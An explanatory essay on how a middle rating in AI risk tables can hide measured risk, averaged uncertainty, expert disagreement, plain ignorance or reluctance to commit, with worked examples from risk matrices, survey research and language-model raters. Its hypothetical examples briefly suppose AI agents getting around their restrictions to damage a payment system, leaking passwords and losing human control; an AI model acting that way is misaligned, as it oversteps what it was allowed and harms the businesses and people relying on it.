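# When ignorance is recorded as a middle value in AI risk assessments

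## What a risk rating is and what it leaves out

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of the harm an AI system might do. Developers, regulators and outside researchers use these assessments to decide whether a system needs more safeguards, or whether to release it at all. The EU's AI Act, like the main international guide for safety standards, treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Assessors often reduce that combination to a rating, such as a number from 1 to 5 or a word like "low", "medium" or "high". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts several formats. A developer may give a full range of possible outcomes with their probabilities, or a single word such as "moderate".

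Suppose a company keeps a table of risk ratings for an AI agent that handles customer refunds, and two of the risks are rated 3 out of 5. The first is that the agent refunds the wrong amount. Staff have checked 200,000 past refunds, found that 2% were wrong, and put the average cost of an error at $40, so the company can budget fairly closely for next year's losses. The second is that the agent gets around its restrictions and does lasting damage to the payment system. That has never happened at the company, and the two engineers who know the system best disagree about whether it could.

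A reader who has only the table cannot tell these risks apart, and may well give them the same budget and attention. The 3 for wrong refunds is a measurement, but the 3 for the runaway agent might be a considered estimate, a compromise between the engineers, or a number someone had to enter because the form didn't allow a blank. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that scores are easy to compare and add up but can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when managers use them to compare unlike risks or allocate resources.

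### The quantities behind the number

Likelihood is how probable a harm is, per occasion or over a stated period, such as the 2% chance that a given refund is wrong. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, such as the $40 that an average error costs. Most ratings of either use an ordinal scale, whose levels have an order but no fixed spacing. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. *A Treatise on Probability* (Keynes, 1921) makes the same point about physical measurement, where values may have a definite order even though it is meaningless to call one double another. Adding or averaging ordinal ratings can therefore produce errors.

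A probability distribution is a list of the possible outcomes with the probability of each. For the runaway agent, an assessor willing to write one down might put the chance of no loss next year at 40%, of a $1 million loss at 50%, of a $10 million loss at 9%, and of a $1 billion loss at 1%. The median is the middle value, with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. Here it is $1 million. The mean is the sum of the outcomes after multiplying each by its probability, which is $11.4 million. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where the rare and extreme outcomes lie. Here it is the billion-dollar loss, which contributes $10 million of the $11.4 million mean. Tail risk is the part of a risk that lies in such improbable and very harmful outcomes, and a rating based on a typical year will miss nearly all of it.

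### Four kinds of ignorance

The simplest kind of ignorance is chance variation, as when we know the probabilities for a fair die but not the next throw. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, borrowed a commercial example from the economist von Mangoldt. A champagne producer cannot predict which bottles will burst, but the proportion that do is so steady that the loss becomes a fixed cost, like labour. Wrong refunds are a risk of this kind.

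Lacking data about a well-defined quantity is a different problem. Knight imagined an urn with three red balls for every black one. One man knows the ratio, and another knows only that the urn holds both colours. The second man could count the balls to find the ratio, but Knight observed that until he does, he has to bet as if the chances were even. Someone who had counted a different urn and found equal numbers of each colour would give the same even odds with far better reason. Anyone who heard only the two figures would think they were equally well founded.

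Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for cases in which the probabilities are unknown. He thought this usually happens because the situation is close to unique, so there is no group of similar cases to count. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory, who still forms an estimate and also judges how far to trust it. Knight insisted that these are two separate judgements and that action depends as much on the trust as on the estimate, but a single rating records only the estimate.

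Knight allowed that the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty is one of degree, because no case is wholly unique. He also conceded that someone facing a single isolated decision will act the same way under both, since he has to turn his opinion into odds in either case. That is true for the person making the decision, but it is less help to the reader of a risk table, who may have to decide whether to pay for more evidence and so needs to know whether more evidence exists.

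The last kind of ignorance concerns outcomes that nobody has listed. Knight mentioned it only in passing, but it is central to the account of AI risk in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). The paper sorts catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An assessor cannot assign a probability to a specific event that nobody has thought of. They can add a line for "anything else" and give it a probability, but they would have no description of the event from which to judge its severity.

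Imagining more events leaves fewer overlooked, but it doesn't establish how probable they are. Carpenter and colleagues take their model from the United States' terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at a stated hour and with a stated wind. No such attack had ever taken place. Insurers could work out their losses from these details, as the programme asked, and did not have to estimate how probable the attack was.

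Assessors face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible outcomes are or even what those outcomes are.

### Why AI risks often involve deep uncertainty

When regulators worry that a new drug will damage the liver, Carpenter and colleagues write, they already know what liver damage is and how harmful it is. They don't yet know how often it occurs at a given dose, but trials can measure that. Medicine took more than a century to develop a shared vocabulary for side effects, ways to diagnose them, and reports that statisticians can count. Carpenter and colleagues argue that for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, analysts cannot yet list all the relevant events, let alone count them.

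Even the harms that analysts have listed have few precedents. Ziosi and colleagues say that loss of control (an AI system that people can no longer correct or stop) is harder to measure because there is no historical data. They also attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of technical change. Fast change also makes existing evidence out of date. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their ability to develop a viable weapon. The exercise tested only those teams with the model they had, so it could not establish whether similar teams would do better later or find other uses for such models.

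A wide range of uses also makes a system's risk harder to rate. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2025, in *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality*) point out that general-purpose systems can perform tasks they weren't trained for. Nobody can therefore list all their uses and misuses beforehand, or say who will be exposed to the results. Some misuses are easy to foresee. For example, once a model can write code, someone will try to make it write malware, but Zanotti and colleagues see no clear way to attach a probability to this before the system is in wide use.

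They apply this to only some AI systems, and suggest that ordinary risk estimates may be workable for systems built on explicit symbolic rules and confined to controlled settings. Counting also works for the refund errors. Deep uncertainty therefore affects only some risks, and a single table can easily include risks with and without it.

### The principle of indifference

Someone who has no idea how to rate a risk can appeal to the principle of indifference, an old rule that Keynes named. It assigns the same probability to each of several alternatives when there is no known reason to favour one. This is clearly sensible in some settings. If a prize is behind one of three doors and nothing distinguishes the doors, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* finds little to object to in giving each door a probability of one third. On a five-point scale, the rule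 gives each level a probability of one fifth, and the middle of that distribution is 3. An assessor who knows nothing about a risk can therefore seem to justify a middle rating.

If options get equal probabilities whenever there is no reason to favour one, the result depends on how the options are divided. Keynes gave the example of a book whose colour one has not seen. It is either red or not red, and with no reason to favour either, the probability of red is one half. The same reasoning gives one half for black and one half for blue. The three probabilities add up to one and a half, but their total cannot exceed one because the book cannot be more than one of these colours.

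An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does the same with a continuous quantity. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want to know the probability that a cube has sides of half a foot or less. If all side lengths are equally probable, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with half-foot sides has faces of 1/4 square foot and a volume of 1/8 cubic foot, so the answer to the same question is 1/4 if all face areas are equally probable and 1/8 if all volumes are.

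Rating scales have this problem too. On a five-level scale, each level might stand for a band of yearly probability, with narrow bands at the bottom because small probabilities matter when the harm is large. An assessor with no information could spread belief evenly over the five levels, or evenly over the probabilities from 0 to 100%.

| Level | Yearly probability of the harm | Belief spread evenly over levels | Belief spread evenly over probabilities |
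|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1% | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | 20% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | above 50% | 20% | 50% |

If an assessor spreads belief evenly over the levels, the middle of that belief falls at level 3. If the assessor spreads it evenly over probabilities, the middle falls on the border between levels 4 and 5. The assessor knows equally little in both cases, so the rating that results from ignorance in effect depends on where the bands were drawn.

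One attempt to save the principle of indifference is to apply it only to the finest division of the options. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton tests this idea on two coins. Counting heads gives three options (none, one or two), each with probability 1/3. Listing each coin separately gives four options, each with probability 1/4, which is right for fair tosses. But justifying that answer depends on knowledge of how tossing works. If the coins lie in a collector's display case instead, the collector has probably turned them to show one of each face, which would make the four options unequally likely. A continuous quantity, such as the colour of a book or the probability of a harm, has no finest division.

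The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried another repair, requiring the same probabilities for any two versions of a problem that are really equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as progress in the cases where it singles out one answer. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel concludes that Jaynes's solution fails and that the paradox still refutes the principle in its general form. A narrower rule seems to survive for dice, doors and other cases where people have good reason to trust a symmetry, but an unprecedented AI risk has no such symmetry.

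Defenders of the principle reply that assigning unequal probabilities would claim knowledge the assessor lacks. Critics answer that assigning equal ones does too, and that it would be better to give a range of probabilities, perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1, or no probability at all. Norton accepts that people should treat alike what they cannot tell apart, but he denies that a probability can always express this. Someone wholly ignorant of the coins in the display case has no more reason to expect "exactly one head" than "heads on the first coin and tails on the second", even though the first description also covers tails on the first coin and heads on the second. Probabilities cannot represent this ignorance, because the probability of exactly one head must be the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. The logician George Boole, whom Keynes quotes, proposed writing complete ignorance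 of an event as 0/0, an expression with no definite value, instead of 1/2.

Assessors of AI risk commonly use four tools, and in each they have to record their ignorance in some form. A risk matrix is a grid in which the assessor picks a likelihood level and a severity level for a harm and reads the rating from the cell where they meet. In an expert survey, researchers ask specialists for ratings or probabilities, usually because data are scarce. A developer's safety framework is its policy on which dangerous abilities to test for and at what levels of ability, called capability thresholds, it will apply stronger safeguards. A scorecard is a table of grades for companies or for measures that might make AI safer.

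## What a middle rating can mean

With any of the four tools, at least five situations can lead an assessor to give a rating of 3 out of 5. The examples below are invented and use the five-level scale on which level 3 means a yearly probability of 5% to 20%.

### Five ways to arrive at a 3

The assessor may have good evidence that the risk is moderate. Suppose a company wants to know how likely its AI help desk is to go down for more than a day in the coming year. Last year, 24 of 200 similar help desks did, or 12%, which is well inside level 3. A reader can check for this kind of evidence by asking how many cases the rating is based on, because this assessor can give a number.

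A second assessor has to rate the chance that a coding agent will leak the company's passwords during the year, which depends on a new, untested filter. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the filter works, which would make the chance of a leak 0.5%, and a 30% chance that it doesn't, which would make it 40%. Her average is 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 12%, so she also writes 3. But the risk belongs at level 1 if the filter works and level 4 if it doesn't. Asking an assessor for the lowest and highest values she finds plausible would reveal this. She would say 0.5% and 40%, while the help desk's assessor might say 8% and 17%.

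For a bet on one agent over one year, 12% is the right figure in both cases, as Knight's remark about isolated decisions would suggest. The difference matters when many agents depend on the same filter. A company running 100 of them should expect about 12 leaks on average, but it will get either almost none or about 40. The difference also affects what to test. Testing the filter would change the second rating to 1 or 4, while another year of outage records would hardly change the first.

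Averaging can also hide a disagreement between people. Suppose four specialists rate how likely a new model is to help someone carry out a biological attack within a year. Two choose 1 and two choose 5, and the summary reports the average, 3. Asking whether anyone chose 3 is enough to expose the disagreement. Averaging the ratings is also doubtful because the scale is ordinal. If the low raters had 0.5% in mind and the high raters 60%, the average probability is about 30%, which corresponds to a rating of 4. Publishing the separate answers avoids the problem. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, does this for a 2005 survey that asked experts how likely avian flu was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years.

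Sometimes a rater picks the middle value because he has no evidence to go on. Suppose a purchasing officer has to rate the chance that a supplier's chatbot will reveal personal data from its training. He has seen neither the data nor any test results, but the form accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 5, so he enters 3. If someone asked whether the 3 was an estimate, he would probably say that he didn't know the chance. *‘Don’t know’ responding and estimates of perceived risk*, by Kiviniemi, Ellis and colleagues, found that forms without a "don't know" option can also distort results when people estimate their own health risks.

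In the last case, the assessor has a view but withholds it. For example, a tester thinks a model deserves a 5 for helping users write malware. A 5 would delay the launch, and she would have to defend it to colleagues who want to ship. A 1 would look terrible after an accident, so she writes 3. It helps to ask whether she would give the same rating anonymously. Professional analysts have long shown a related reluctance to commit themselves. Sherman Kent, who worked on intelligence estimates at the CIA, complained that analysts would not state their confidence explicitly, and according to Issues in Science and Technology, this largely persists. Climate scientists have met similar resistance, even though readers have taken vague forecasts to be more confident than the forecasters intended.

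### Fifty-fifty answers

Most of the evidence that people use a middle value to record ignorance comes from surveys that ask for percentages. In several surveys in the 1990s, a suspicious number of people answered exactly 50 when asked how likely they thought fairly improbable events were, such as dying of breast cancer. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies to find out why. They concluded that the excess came from open questions, which required respondents to supply a number themselves. It vanished when respondents were shown a scale with explicit options.

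People say "it's fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know, and if an interviewer asks for a number, they can answer "50" and mean the same thing. In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) studied what makes this more common, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. Respondents gave fewer 50s when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked about the risk to one person. Answers of 50 were more common among children, less educated adults, people who were worse with numbers, and people thinking about events over which they felt they had little control.

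The number of people who answer 50% can be very large. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) collects figures from American surveys, mostly the Health and Retirement Study, which follows older people.

| Question | Year | Respondents | Share answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-digit inflation within about ten years | 1998 | 18,884 | 32% |
| A major depression within about ten years | 2006 | 16,754 | 24% |
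| Shares worth more in a year's time | 2008 | 15,727 | 21% |
| Living to 75 or more | 1998 | 9,905 | 25% |

If everyone rounded to the nearest ten and the answers were spread evenly, each of the eleven possible answers would get about 9% of responses. This is only a rough baseline for judging the excess of 50% answers, since 50% is a sensible answer to some of these questions.

Gouret found a way to identify some of the answers that reflected no real belief. In three rounds of another survey, between 1999 and 2001, interviewers asked Americans to imagine investing $1,000 in a share fund and to give the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth a year later. They then asked for the chance that it would be worth more than certain amounts. Suppose someone answers $600 and $1,100, and is then asked for the chance that the investment will be worth over $500. Since their lowest possible value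 was $600, they should answer close to 100%. Someone who answers 50% is not using the same beliefs for both answers, and probably has no firm beliefs about the investment's value. By this test, at least 65% of the 50% answers carried no information.

In the first round, Gouret classed 56 of the 80 answers of 50% as uninformative and could not classify the other 24. The test could never have classed an answer of 50% as well informed, because 50% always fails when the amount in the question falls outside the respondent's own range, and the test is inconclusive when the amount falls inside it. The result still shows that many people say 50% when their own earlier answers rule it out, which is a serious problem for anyone who takes such numbers literally.

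It is simpler to ask people what they meant by their answers. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, and then say whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. People were more likely to say they did not know when they had answered 50% than when they had given another answer. The probabilities they called good estimates were also more closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists than the probabilities they gave without knowing, which is some evidence that they described their answers accurately.

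The Health and Retirement Study put a similar question in 2008, but only to people who had answered 50% about the stock market. It asked whether they meant that a rise and a fall were about equally likely or that they were unsure of the chances, and researchers then left the unsure ones out of their analysis. Gouret objects that this misses many uninformative answers, because between 24% and 40% of those he identified were at other numbers, mainly multiples of ten or five. *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2012) builds its model of survival expectations on the hypothesis that 0% and 100% can signal great uncertainty just as 50% can. A follow-up question about AI risk should therefore cover every rating in the table. A 1 from someone who knows nothing may do more damage than a 3, because nobody is likely to look at that risk again.

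Rounding also makes middle ratings harder to interpret. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, found that about half of respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than near the centre, while only about 5% did the reverse. Someone who distinguishes 2% from 4% may still answer 50% for anything from 40% to 60%. That person has a belief, but it is much vaguer than "50%" suggests.

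*What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) proposed a method for redistributing the excess answers of 50%. This may improve estimates of what a group believes, but it cannot recover what any one person believed, and a risk table often depends on one person. Changing the answer format seems more promising. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned a representative sample of Dutch people to an open question or to one of two visual lines from 0% to 100%. Both lines reduced answers of 50%, and also of 0% and 100%, especially among people who were worse with numbers. Where the formats differed in how well answers matched people's health and behaviour, the lines did slightly better.

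These results do not apply directly to a five-point form. A form that prints the numbers 1 to 5 shows its options, as did the formats that removed the excess of 50s, and no common phrase for ignorance contains the number 3. But people who don't know still have to tick something, and removing the excess at 50% may only spread their uninformed answers across other values. Evidence from short printed scales is needed to tell whether these people favour the middle.

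### Midpoints and risk matrices

*Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* describes two studies in which people read 46 short accounts of legal disputes and said whether an AI or a human should decide each one. The first study offered four options with no midpoint, because Japanese respondents tend to choose the middle category. The second offered five, and participants chose the midpoint 27.2% of the time on average, compared with the 20% that an even spread would give. The median was 20%, and a minority chose the midpoint for more than half of the disputes, so the excess seems to come largely from a few people with a strong habit of choosing it. Varying the emotional priming and how typical the disputes were did not affect how often people chose the midpoint.

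A count like this does not show what participants meant by the midpoint. They may have chosen it because they thought an AI and a human would do equally well, because they had no opinion, or because they wanted to finish. Removing the midpoint, as the first study did, makes every participant choose a side, including those who have no reason to. An assessor with no basis for choosing 3 on a five-point scale has no better basis for choosing 2 or 3 on a four-point scale.

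People can also choose the middle because they think a risk is ordinary. In a British study on communicating personal risk of dying from COVID-19, many participants put the chance of death for an infected person with no risk factors at around 5% to 20%, a large overestimate. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* suggests several possible reasons, including that an average risk "feels like" 50% or the middle of a slider. Several participants' written comments suggested this too. An AI assessor could easily give a 3 to a chatbot that seems about as risky as other chatbots, without checking what probability a 3 stands for.

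In *Risk matrix input data biases*, Smith, Siefert and Drain (2009) looked for such distortions in risk matrices that companies had filled in. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, which should make likelihood ratings bunch towards the centre of a matrix. Using regression and other statistical tests, Smith and colleagues found evidence of this bunching. They also found that assessors systematically raised the severity of harms, and that there was a diagonal bias in where the points fell on the grid.

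People who know a risk well may also centre their ratings this way. An engineer might know that a failure happens once in a thousand years and still feel that the lowest level understates it. A cluster in the middle does not prove a bias by itself, because the risks left in a matrix may really be moderate more often than not. Companies have little reason to list trivial risks, and they tend to fix a fault that is almost certain to cause trouble. To measure the bias directly, a researcher needs items whose correct rating is already known.

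### Language models as raters

Tests with known answers exist for language models, which are now often used as raters. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) used a dementia screening test in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Human raters had scored each drawing from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers selected 597 drawings, about 100 for each score, and gave them to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet with a description of all six levels. These models are all older than today's leading ones. For comparison, the researchers trained image classifiers on drawings of the same kind.

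The language models' scores were too close to the middle at both ends of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Errors towards the centre made up 34.0% of its scores, compared with 25.6% for the best classifier. This barely showed in the usual summary figures, because a score that is slightly too central still counts as close. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score 92% of the time, and the classifier did so 91% of the time.

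Some error toward the middle is unavoidable, since a rater who misjudges a drawing that deserves a 0 can only score it too high. GPT-5 also made larger errors overall than the classifier, so the gap between 34.0% and 25.6% may partly reflect general inaccuracy. Its scores at the top of the scale are also hard to interpret, because it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could award top marks but held back, but it looks at least as much like an inability to tell the two groups apart. The evidence for reluctance is stronger at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to only 2 of the drawings that deserved a 1, compared with about a third of those that deserved a 0. It could evidently detect a difference, but applied too strict a standard for a 0.

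Changing the prompt helped only partly. When the researchers showed GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each level, its accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on drawings that deserved a 0. When they removed medical language, which they suspected was making the model cautious, accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%. The same shift toward middle scores appeared in a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may learn to avoid extreme scores from the human preferences used in their training, but did not test this.

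In other tests, the favoured score isn't always central. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compares model ratings of videos with human ones. Qwen's ratings clustered near the midpoint, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.82 against 1.43 for people. Gemini's ratings were too low, averaging 2.66 against 3.51 for people, but they correlated more strongly with the human ratings than Qwen's did (0.38 against 0.24). Giving the models examples or asking them to reason step by step reduced the clustering but didn't remove it, and step-by-step reasoning made the downward shift worse. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which concerns models that grade written answers, the preferred score was 4.

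There is sound evidence that some models compress their ratings, but much less evidence of a general preference for the middle. Even GPT-5's errors with the clocks mostly turned 0s into 1s and 5s into 4s. All of these tests also gave the model something to look at, whereas a model rating an unprecedented AI risk may have no relevant evidence. Its 3 could then be a compressed score, a guess, or both.

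### When the assessor means it

Many people who write 3 mean a moderate risk. This fits the fifty-fifty research, in which 50% was a sign of ignorance more often than other answers were, but some people gave it as a real estimate. Gouret therefore warns against deleting all the 50s. The research is mostly about members of the public, and those with less education and less skill with numbers were the most likely to say 50%. A safety engineer who works with probabilities every week may be much less likely to do so.

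This is a good reason not to treat every 3 as a disguised "don't know", but a weaker reason to take every 3 at face value, because skill with numbers can't make up for missing data. The engineer who rates an untested filter may calculate correctly and still give a 3 that describes neither of the outcomes she expects. Professional training also doesn't remove the pressure to avoid an awkward rating, and it may well put people in jobs where that pressure is stronger.

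Checking ratings against what later happens can't separate a middle rating based on good evidence from one that averages over uncertainty. Suppose a 3 means a 5% to 20% chance of harm a year, and 100 companies are rated 3 for leaks. Each has its own untested filter, 70 of which work. About 12 of the companies will suffer a leak that year, which is consistent with their ratings, although none of them faced a moderate risk. For catastrophic harms, there will be no useful count of outcomes to check the ratings against.

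The better data come from the assessors, at the time they give the rating.

| Why the rating is 3 | Range the assessor finds plausible | Ratings by separate assessors | Effect of asking anonymously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | Narrow, around 3 | Close together | None |
| One person's averaged uncertainty | Wide | May be close together | None |
| Averaged disagreement | May be narrow for each person | Far apart | Little |
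| No knowledge and no box for it | The whole scale, or no answer | May cluster at 3 | Little |
| Reluctance to commit | May leave out 3 altogether | May cluster at 3 | Moves away from 3 |

No single column is enough. A wide range, for instance, could come from an assessor who has thought hard about an untested filter or from one who has never heard of it, and only their reasons would show which. An organisation could learn more by giving a randomly chosen half of its assessors a form with extra columns for a range and for whether the rating is an estimate. If the share of 3s is much lower on that form, many of the 3s on the ordinary form probably did not mean "moderate". Adding a few risks with well-measured frequencies, such as wrong refunds, would show whether the same people rate towards the middle even when the answer is known.

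## How risk matrices turn a wide range into one cell

A risk matrix reduces everything an assessor believes about a risk to a single cell, which can hide a wide range of possible outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues note that one format the EU's code of practice accepts is a matrix entry, such as "unlikely" probability and "high" impact. The British government scores national risks from 1 to 5 on both axes in its National Risk Register. The July 2026 edition highlights AI-driven cyberattacks on infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* (2026).

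### From three scenarios to one colour

The designer of a risk matrix divides likelihood into four or five levels, usually the rows, and severity into a similar number, the columns. Experts place each risk in one row and one column. Every row and column has a number, and a formula combines the two into a score for the cell. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, found no guidance on which formula to use, though most users multiply the two numbers. The designer colours low-scoring cells green, high-scoring cells red, and those in between yellow or orange.

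Suppose a power company gives an AI agent access to its control software. The company rates likelihood using the levels of the UK register, which *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes. Level 1 is a chance below 0.2%, level 2 is 0.2% to 1%, level 3 is 1% to 5%, level 4 is 5% to 25%, and level 5 is above 25%. The company sets its own severity levels, which are losses of about $10 thousand, $1 million, $100 million, $10 billion and $1 trillion. Its engineers think the agent could cause three kinds of failure in the coming year.

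| Failure | Chance | Loss | Likelihood × severity | Score | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief local outage | 30% | $1 million | 5 × 2 | 10 | $0.3 million |
| Regional blackout | 3% | $100 million | 3 × 3 | 9 | $3 million |
| Long national blackout | 0.1% | $10 billion | 1 × 4 | 4 | $10 million |

The form has room for one likelihood and one severity, so the assessor must choose one scenario. If scores up to 4 are green, 5 to 12 yellow, and 15 or more red, the two smaller failures are yellow and the national blackout is green, although the blackout accounts for three quarters of the expected loss. The assessor could enter any of the three scores and still be using the form correctly. Cox (2008) argues in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that nobody can classify severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that different users may therefore give opposite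 ratings to the same risk.

The regional blackout falls in the centre cell, at level 3 on both axes. An assessor who has no idea what the agent might do and enters 3 for both ends up in the same cell.

Multiplying the levels loses more information. A score of 4 could come from the national blackout, with an expected loss of $10 million, or from a 15% chance of losing $10,000, with an expected loss of $1,500. Multiplication is also the wrong operation for these scales. When each level stands for a fixed multiple of the one below, the levels work like logarithms, and adding logarithms multiplies the quantities they represent. The score should therefore be a sum, with more weight on the axis with bigger steps. Each severity level here is 100 times the one below and each likelihood level about 5 times, so one severity level should count for nearly three likelihood levels. This weighting puts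 the three failures in the right order, with scores of 10.7, 11.6 and 12.4.

Wall reproduces a US Army matrix that gives severity a weight of 0.6 and likelihood a weight of 0.4. The printed scores are weighted sums, although he describes them as products. The weights make one severity level worth only one and a half likelihood levels, and Wall found no explanation for them. A catastrophic event that almost never happens and a marginal event that is highly likely both score 2.8 and are coloured yellow.

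The last step replaces the score with a colour, which also contains a judgement about how much the losses matter. Wall illustrates this with the cost of earthquake damage over 20 years. A simulation gives the full distribution of costs, and the decision-maker then applies their own attitude to loss. In his example, someone whose reference point for a loss is a total cost of 20 units should conclude that the risk is significant, but someone whose reference point is above about 27.8 units should conclude from the same distribution that it isn't. A reader who sees only a yellow cell, and not the distribution, gets the judgement of whoever coloured the grid instead of making their own.

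### The same average rating with very different losses

A risk matrix can lose a lot of information on the severity axis alone. Suppose a failure is certain to happen and the only question is how severe it will be on the power company's five-level scale. The table compares three states of belief about that severity.

| Belief about severity | Mean rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be level 3 | 3 | $100 million |
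| 99% level 3, 1% level 5 | 3.02 | about $10.1 billion |
| 20% on each of the five levels | 3 | about $202 billion |

In the last row, the mean rating is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3. The five losses add up to about $1.01 trillion, so the mean loss is about $202 billion, roughly 2,000 times the loss at level 3. In the middle row, the expected loss is 99% of $100 million plus 1% of $1 trillion, or about $10.1 billion. The 1% chance of the worst level multiplies the expected loss by about 100 but raises the mean rating by only 0.02, which rounding would remove.

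This happens because harm grows much faster than the rating. Levels 1 and 5 are equally far from level 3, so they cancel out when ratings are averaged. In dollars, moving from level 3 to level 5 adds almost $1 trillion in harm, while moving from level 3 to level 1 saves almost $100 million, which is 10,000 times less. Jensen's inequality is the general rule that when a quantity rises more and more steeply along a scale, its average is at least as large as its value at the average point on the scale. The gap usually grows as belief spreads over a wider range.

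The loss at level r on such a scale is 10 to the power 2r + 2 dollars, so averaging the levels means averaging the exponents. The average rating therefore describes the typical order of magnitude of the loss, which may be what someone wants to know about an ordinary year. It is a poor guide to how much money to set aside or spend on prevention.

About 99% of the $202 billion comes from giving the trillion-dollar level a probability of one fifth, which the assessor has no evidence for, so the total is not an estimate of what an unknown risk costs. If the top level gets 1% and the other four share the rest equally, the expected loss falls to about $12.5 billion, even though the assessor is still very unsure. The expected loss depends almost entirely on the probability of the worst level, which a middle rating doesn't show.

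The expected loss also depends on whose losses the scale measures. If a company is worth $5 billion, its owners lose about $5 billion in a disaster at either level 4 ($10 billion) or level 5 ($1 trillion). Belief spread evenly across the levels then gives them an expected loss of about $2 billion, only 20 times the loss at level 3. The other $200 billion falls on customers, neighbours and taxpayers. A developer that measures severity by its own losses will therefore see much less harm in a middle rating than the public should.

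### Filling a gap with the average

Statisticians face a similar problem when a data set has missing values. One quick fix is to fill every gap with the mean of the known values, which leaves the mean unchanged but makes the data look less varied than they probably are. Suppose five of ten risks have well-supported severity ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other five have no rating. Filling the gaps with 3s keeps the mean rating at 3 but cuts the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, from 2 to 1.

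On the power company's scale, filling in the five unrated risks also changes the average loss. If those risks are really like the five rated ones, the average over all ten is about $202 billion. With the filled-in values it appears to be about $101 billion, because they add almost nothing to the total.

Entering a middle rating is cruder than filling gaps with the average of the known ratings. If the rated risks averaged 2, a statistician would fill the gaps with 2, whereas an assessor who enters 3 is using the middle of the form's scale. A careful statistician also records which values are filled in, so that others can leave them out or try different ones. Readers can't do this with an unmarked 3, because they can't tell it from a real rating. The unrated risks may well differ from the rated ones, since a common reason for missing evidence is that the system is new.

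### When a 3 does no damage and when it is too high

When levels are evenly spaced, recording a wide range as its average level does not change the expected loss. Suppose the five levels stand for replies to customers that are one to five days late. Someone who thinks all five levels are equally likely expects an average delay of three days, which is the delay at level 3. The average harm equals the harm at the average level, however wide the spread. A middle rating therefore will not distort a budget as long as the assessor's belief averages 3, though it may still hide a reason to collect more data.

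Most scales fall between these two cases. The next table shows, for steps of different sizes, how much the expected loss exceeds the loss at level 3 when belief is spread evenly across the levels.

| Step from one level to the next | Expected loss compared with level 3 |
|---|---|
| Equal amounts | the same |
| 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 5 times | 6 times |
| 10 times | 22 times |
| 100 times | 2,020 times |

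If each level is only twice as bad as the one below, a middle rating for an unknown risk is off by about half, which is probably no worse than the other errors in the assessment. If each level is ten or more times as bad as the one below, a middle rating can't represent the range.

A 3 can also be far too high. Suppose a company adds a tool that suggests better wording for internal memos. Nobody has assessed it, so someone enters 3, which means $100 million on the power company's scale. The tool cannot send messages or run code, so someone who thought about it for a few minutes might put a 90% chance on level 1 and 10% on level 2. The expected loss is then about $109,000, which the 3 overstates by a factor of about 900. One such entry does little harm, but a table full of them draws attention away from more serious risks.

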